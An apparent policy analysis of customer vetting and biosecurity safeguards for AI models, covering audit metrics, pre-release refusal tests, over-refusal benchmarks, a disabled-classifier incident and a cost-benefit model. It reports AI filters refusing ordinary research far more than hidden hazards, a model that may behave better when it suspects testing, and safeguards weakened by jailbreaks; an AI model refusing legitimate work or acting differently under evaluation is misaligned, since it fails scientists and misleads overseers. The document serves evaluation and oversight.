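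Common rules could also protect both sides when a developer refuses a customer. A developer that turns a customer away on weak but worrying evidence may fear a lawsuit and hesitate to warn its competitors about that customer. A law could shield refusals and warnings made in good faith. In return, the customer should get a reason, a deadline and an appeal to someone other than the seller. OpenAI's Trusted Access terms offer none of these, and Lutnick offered Anthropic none either. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

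The cost of vetting users is mainly a problem for academic developers. A more serious objection to legal requirements is that laws change slowly. Anthropic rewrote its biology filter within two months of launching Fable 5, and new open-weight models keep changing which restrictions still work. A law that listed forbidden topics would soon block help that anyone could get from a downloaded model.

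The June episode is the best argument against giving officials more power. One department disabled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, without a public explanation, over a weakness that Anthropic could reproduce in much less capable models. A government with the same power over biology could favour its own country's companies or quietly discourage research it dislikes. But the department acted without any law on customer vetting, so leaving the field unregulated does not prevent government intervention. A statute could limit officials as well as companies if it required officials to publish their criteria and defend a suspension before a judge within days.

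Legislators could reasonably start with a narrow duty to screen DNA orders, because suppliers have years of experience with screening and the duty would cost most buyers little. For AI models, a law could require vetting of users who want a small class of the most dangerous help, guarantee them a right to appeal, and let a technical body set the list of topics and revise it every few months.

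## Testing whether the controls work

A biotech company choosing between two access programmes, or an official deciding whether to make one compulsory, needs to know both what misuse a programme stops and which legitimate users it turns away. A developer can easily make either result look good at the expense of the other, by rejecting every applicant or approving them all.

### Figures to ask for

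| Measure | What it shows | Do OpenAI or Anthropic publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get a useful answer | How well training and classifiers work | In part, and outside testers publish more |
| Legitimate requests blocked before approval | What the restrictions cost unvetted users | In part |
| Legitimate requests blocked after approval | Whether approval is worth applying for | Apparently not |
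| Time from application to decision | How long honest customers wait | Apparently not |
| Approval rate by type of applicant | Whether start-ups, academics and foreign organisations get a fair chance | Apparently not |
| Share of flags that prove real | Whether monitoring finds misuse or mostly bothers scientists | Only individual cases and one internal review |
| Time from the first sign of misuse to loss of access | How much help a dishonest customer gets | Apparently not |

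The published figures are mostly about models and filters. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 describes how the company vets, monitors and cuts off customers, but gives no approval rates, decision times or revocation times. The figures on filters can also be hard for a buyer to use. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks that The Next Web reported in August shows how much Anthropic's filter improved, but not how often it still blocks a harmless question.

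A developer could also define its measures in ways that make its controls look better than they are. If it decides easy applications within days and leaves the hard ones open, its average decision time will look short, so the figure should include applications that are still waiting. Approval rates should count applicants who gave up halfway. The time to revoke access should start with the first suspicious request. Otherwise, a developer that takes three months to notice misuse and an hour to close the account could report a time of one hour.

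The share of flags that turn out to be correct needs the most careful interpretation. Attackers are so rare that even an excellent classifier will produce mostly false alarms, so a low share does not mean that the monitoring is bad. Many flags are also never resolved. Volz reported that Anthropic could not determine whether the research in its five biology cases was legitimate. An auditor should therefore ask how many flags turned out harmless, how many revealed a breach of the rules, and how many nobody could resolve.

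### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest general model, on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the public release on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio decided how to test it.

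One test measured whether an AI agent would help someone get dangerous sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The variants responded very differently.

| Variant | Safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Early variant | Biology classifiers off, refusal training in place | 2.1% |
| Updated variant | Biology classifiers off, refusal training in place | 100% |
| Three production configurations | All safeguards on | 100% |
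| "Railfree" variant, which OpenAI did not release | No biology safeguards | 0% |

The 2.1% was a surprise because earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every such request with their classifiers off. In some cases the early variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio thought the substitution could reduce the direct risk, but that someone might still apply the advice to a dangerous sequence.

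SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. The new variant refused every request in this test, even without the classifiers. In the configurations with production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request from the start.

Testing only the finished product would therefore have given a result of 100% both before and after the correction, and would not have revealed that one of its two layers had almost stopped working. The classifiers would still have protected the public. But a jailbreak can get past a classifier, and a developer may turn classifiers off for trusted customers. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, for example, runs without real-time blocking. If OpenAI had given approved customers the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same terms, little except the vetting and later monitoring would have kept a dishonest customer from getting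 this kind of help. Before removing a layer for vetted scientists, a developer should test the remaining layers without it.

The correction was fast, but a fix that follows a specific complaint can be narrow. Testing requests of the same kind that OpenAI had not seen would be a stronger check than repeating the original test.

The model's abilities had hardly changed. It scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology tests. Without safeguards, it scored 69.8% on the screening task, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor. A safeguard can therefore fail in a new model that is no more dangerous than the old one, and a developer that tests thoroughly only when a model approaches a new capability threshold would miss the failure.

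OpenAI itself found that both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it then changed the boundaries for refusing high-risk requests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its refusal rate in tests would be misleadingly high, which is another reason to compare test results with real use.

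### What the other outside tests found

A perfect score on one task is weak evidence that a model's safeguards work in general. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the version intended for release also refused the DNA screening task outright. But it refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts in the much broader BioTIER set and answered 99% of the safe ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

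The right refusal rate also depends on who is asking. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides the 398 hazardous prompts into 249 on catastrophic topics and 149 on dual-use research. A model that followed the common standard proposed by Marshall and colleagues would refuse all 398 for the public, but only the 249 on catastrophic topics, or about 63%, for an approved virologist. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of 66% is close to the virologist's rate, but it doesn't show whether the model refused the right prompts.

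An auditor could therefore use BioTIER to measure what approval changes, by running the same prompts through an ordinary account and an approved one and comparing the answers for each group of prompts. If the approved account still refused most of the 149 dual-use prompts, the vetting would have been of little use to the customer. If it answered the catastrophic prompts, the exemption would be too broad. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison.

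Averages can also hide a gap on one topic. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one catastrophic topic, which they did not name. Even the four most cautious models, all from Anthropic, answered up to 83% of those prompts. A regulator should ask for results by topic, though the developer may have good reason not to publish them.

Ordinary research can set off more refusals than a hidden danger does. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, gave AI agents 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of model and agent software:

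- Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the ordinary tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards.
- Nearly every combination refused the ordinary tasks more often.
- The gap widened as the tasks involved organisms that require stricter containment, up to the second-highest biosafety level.

Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had examined the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the ordinary tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the ordinary ones, so the stricter combinations were more cautious in general but not much better at telling the two apart. When Wintermute and colleagues asked the models to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised slightly more of the hazards, but the filters blocked so many requests that few such judgements remained.

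These results probably make the filters look worse than they are in normal use. The testers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, and they do not consider every ordinary task perfectly safe. Some of the testers also work for LatchBio, whose customers are biologists who would benefit from fewer refusals. Even so, a company whose agents run long analyses should test a typical project before buying, because one refusal can stop the whole task.

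LatchBio reported a better balance for Grok 4.6 in September. Its safeguards relied mostly on the model's own behaviour and caused no mistaken refusals in LatchBio's other biology tests. But SecureBio found that the refusal rate of its successor, Grok 4.7, fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November. A buyer should therefore ask when each figure was measured and repeat important tests during the contract.

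BioTIER also doesn't cover an attacker who spends weeks breaking a project into pieces, because each prompt is a single question without tools. It does not yet test resistance to jailbreaks or requests in languages other than English, but SecureBio plans to add both.

### Whether anyone has tested the vetting

All these tests measure how a model or a filter responds to text. Developers' own reports focus on what a model can do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes new tests of whether GPT-6.2 can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent computational methods and run a simulated laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology and chemistry tests for a model that only vetted customers can use. None of these tests shows whether the reviewers who vet customers would recognise a false application.

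No outside group appears to have published a test in which someone applies to an AI biology programme under false pretences. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the closest equivalent, an accidental gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from people supplied by outside vendors to rate and test its models.

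About 50,000 people had such access, and the great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic found that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers described in its safety policy. The company thought an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts later. It used Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

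Finding 62 transcripts among about 133 million exchanges is mild evidence that serious misuse was rare, but not that the vetting worked, because the number would be just as low if almost none of the 50,000 people had wanted a weapon. Anthropic also relied on its own model for the search. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

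A direct test could copy the one MIT researchers ran when they ordered influenza fragments from DNA suppliers. Testers would apply in the names of invented companies with plausible stories, and mix these with applications from real but unusual customers, such as a two-person start-up or a virologist at a foreign university. The developer's management would have to agree beforehand, because a false statement breaches OpenAI's terms. The reviewers would not know which applications were false. The test would end at approval, before anyone used the model.

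A test using false applicants would have to be fairly large to show that few get through. If reviewers caught all 30 applicants in a test, the true share that gets through could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. They would have to catch 300 in a row to lower that limit to 1%. Nobody will send 300 false applications to a programme with a few hundred customers, but even 30 would be enough to reveal a very weak check.

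This test would still miss qualified scientists who lie only about their intentions. An auditor could partly cover this gap with a drill in which an employee of a cooperating customer starts asking about work outside the approved project. The auditor would record whether the developer noticed, how quickly, and how it responded. The requests could be harmless, since a mismatch with the declared purpose is enough to test the monitoring.

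### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the missing figures affect the verdict on a programme. Harm means the damage society could expect from attackers using the model without controls, and benefit means what legitimate customers would gain if they all had full access.

| Group | Share of the harm or benefit | Share stopped or approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
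| Novices | 50% of the harm | 90% stopped | 45% |
| Trained individuals | 30% of the harm | 50% stopped | 15% |
| Organised groups | 20% of the harm | 10% stopped | 2% |
| **All attackers** | | | **62% of the harm stopped** |
| Large firms | 50% of the benefit | 95% approved | 47.5% |
| Start-ups | 30% of the benefit | 60% approved | 18% |
| Academics | 20% of the benefit | 40% approved | 8% |
| **All customers** | | | **73.5% of the benefit reached** |

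Some attackers stopped by the controls will switch to a model without them. If 40% of the stopped harm happens anyway for this reason, the controls prevent 60% of 62%, or about 37%, of the expected harm. Society also loses 26.5% of the benefit. In this example, the controls are worthwhile if the expected harm is more than 0.71 times the benefit (26.5 divided by 37.2). The next table changes one assumption at a time.

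| Assumption | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Worthwhile if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 37% | 26.5% | 0.71 times the benefit |
| No attacker finds another model | 62% | 26.5% | 0.43 times |
| 80% of the stopped harm happens anyway | 12% | 26.5% | 2.1 times |
| Novices carry 10% of the harm, trained individuals 50%, groups 40% | 23% | 26.5% | 1.2 times |
| Approved customers lose three months of the year waiting | 37% | 45% | 1.2 times |
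| Refused customers get half the benefit from other models | 37% | 13% | 0.36 times |
| 90% of start-ups and 80% of academics are approved, with no loss of safety | 37% | 9.5% | 0.26 times |

The availability of other models makes the largest difference, and no developer controls it. As open-weight models approach closed ones in capability, the case for restrictions moves from the second row of the table towards the third. But refused customers can also use good open models, so they lose less benefit, which offsets part of the change.

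The original result also depends heavily on novices, who account for 45 of the 62 percentage points. The trial at Active Site found little evidence that 2025 models could help novices complete a whole project. If most of the danger comes from trained people, the controls prevent much less, and the quality of the vetting matters more.

Faster decisions and fairer approvals improve the result without weakening the controls. Developers could measure both from their own records, but unfortunately neither company appears to publish these figures.

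The same model can help with narrower decisions. Suppose a developer could approve all academics instead of 40%, but would then stop 30% of the harm from trained individuals, down from 50%. Customers would gain another 12% of the total benefit. The controls would stop 6 percentage points less of the total harm, or 3.6 points after allowing for attackers who would have found another AI model. The change would be worthwhile unless the total expected harm was more than about 3.3 times the total benefit.

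The result then depends on the ratio of expected harm to benefit, which is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose the benefit is worth $2 billion a year and an attack would cost $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of an attack without controls is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, half the benefit, and the controls in the original example cost more than they save. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is five times the benefit, so the controls are clearly worthwhile, but approving every academic is not.
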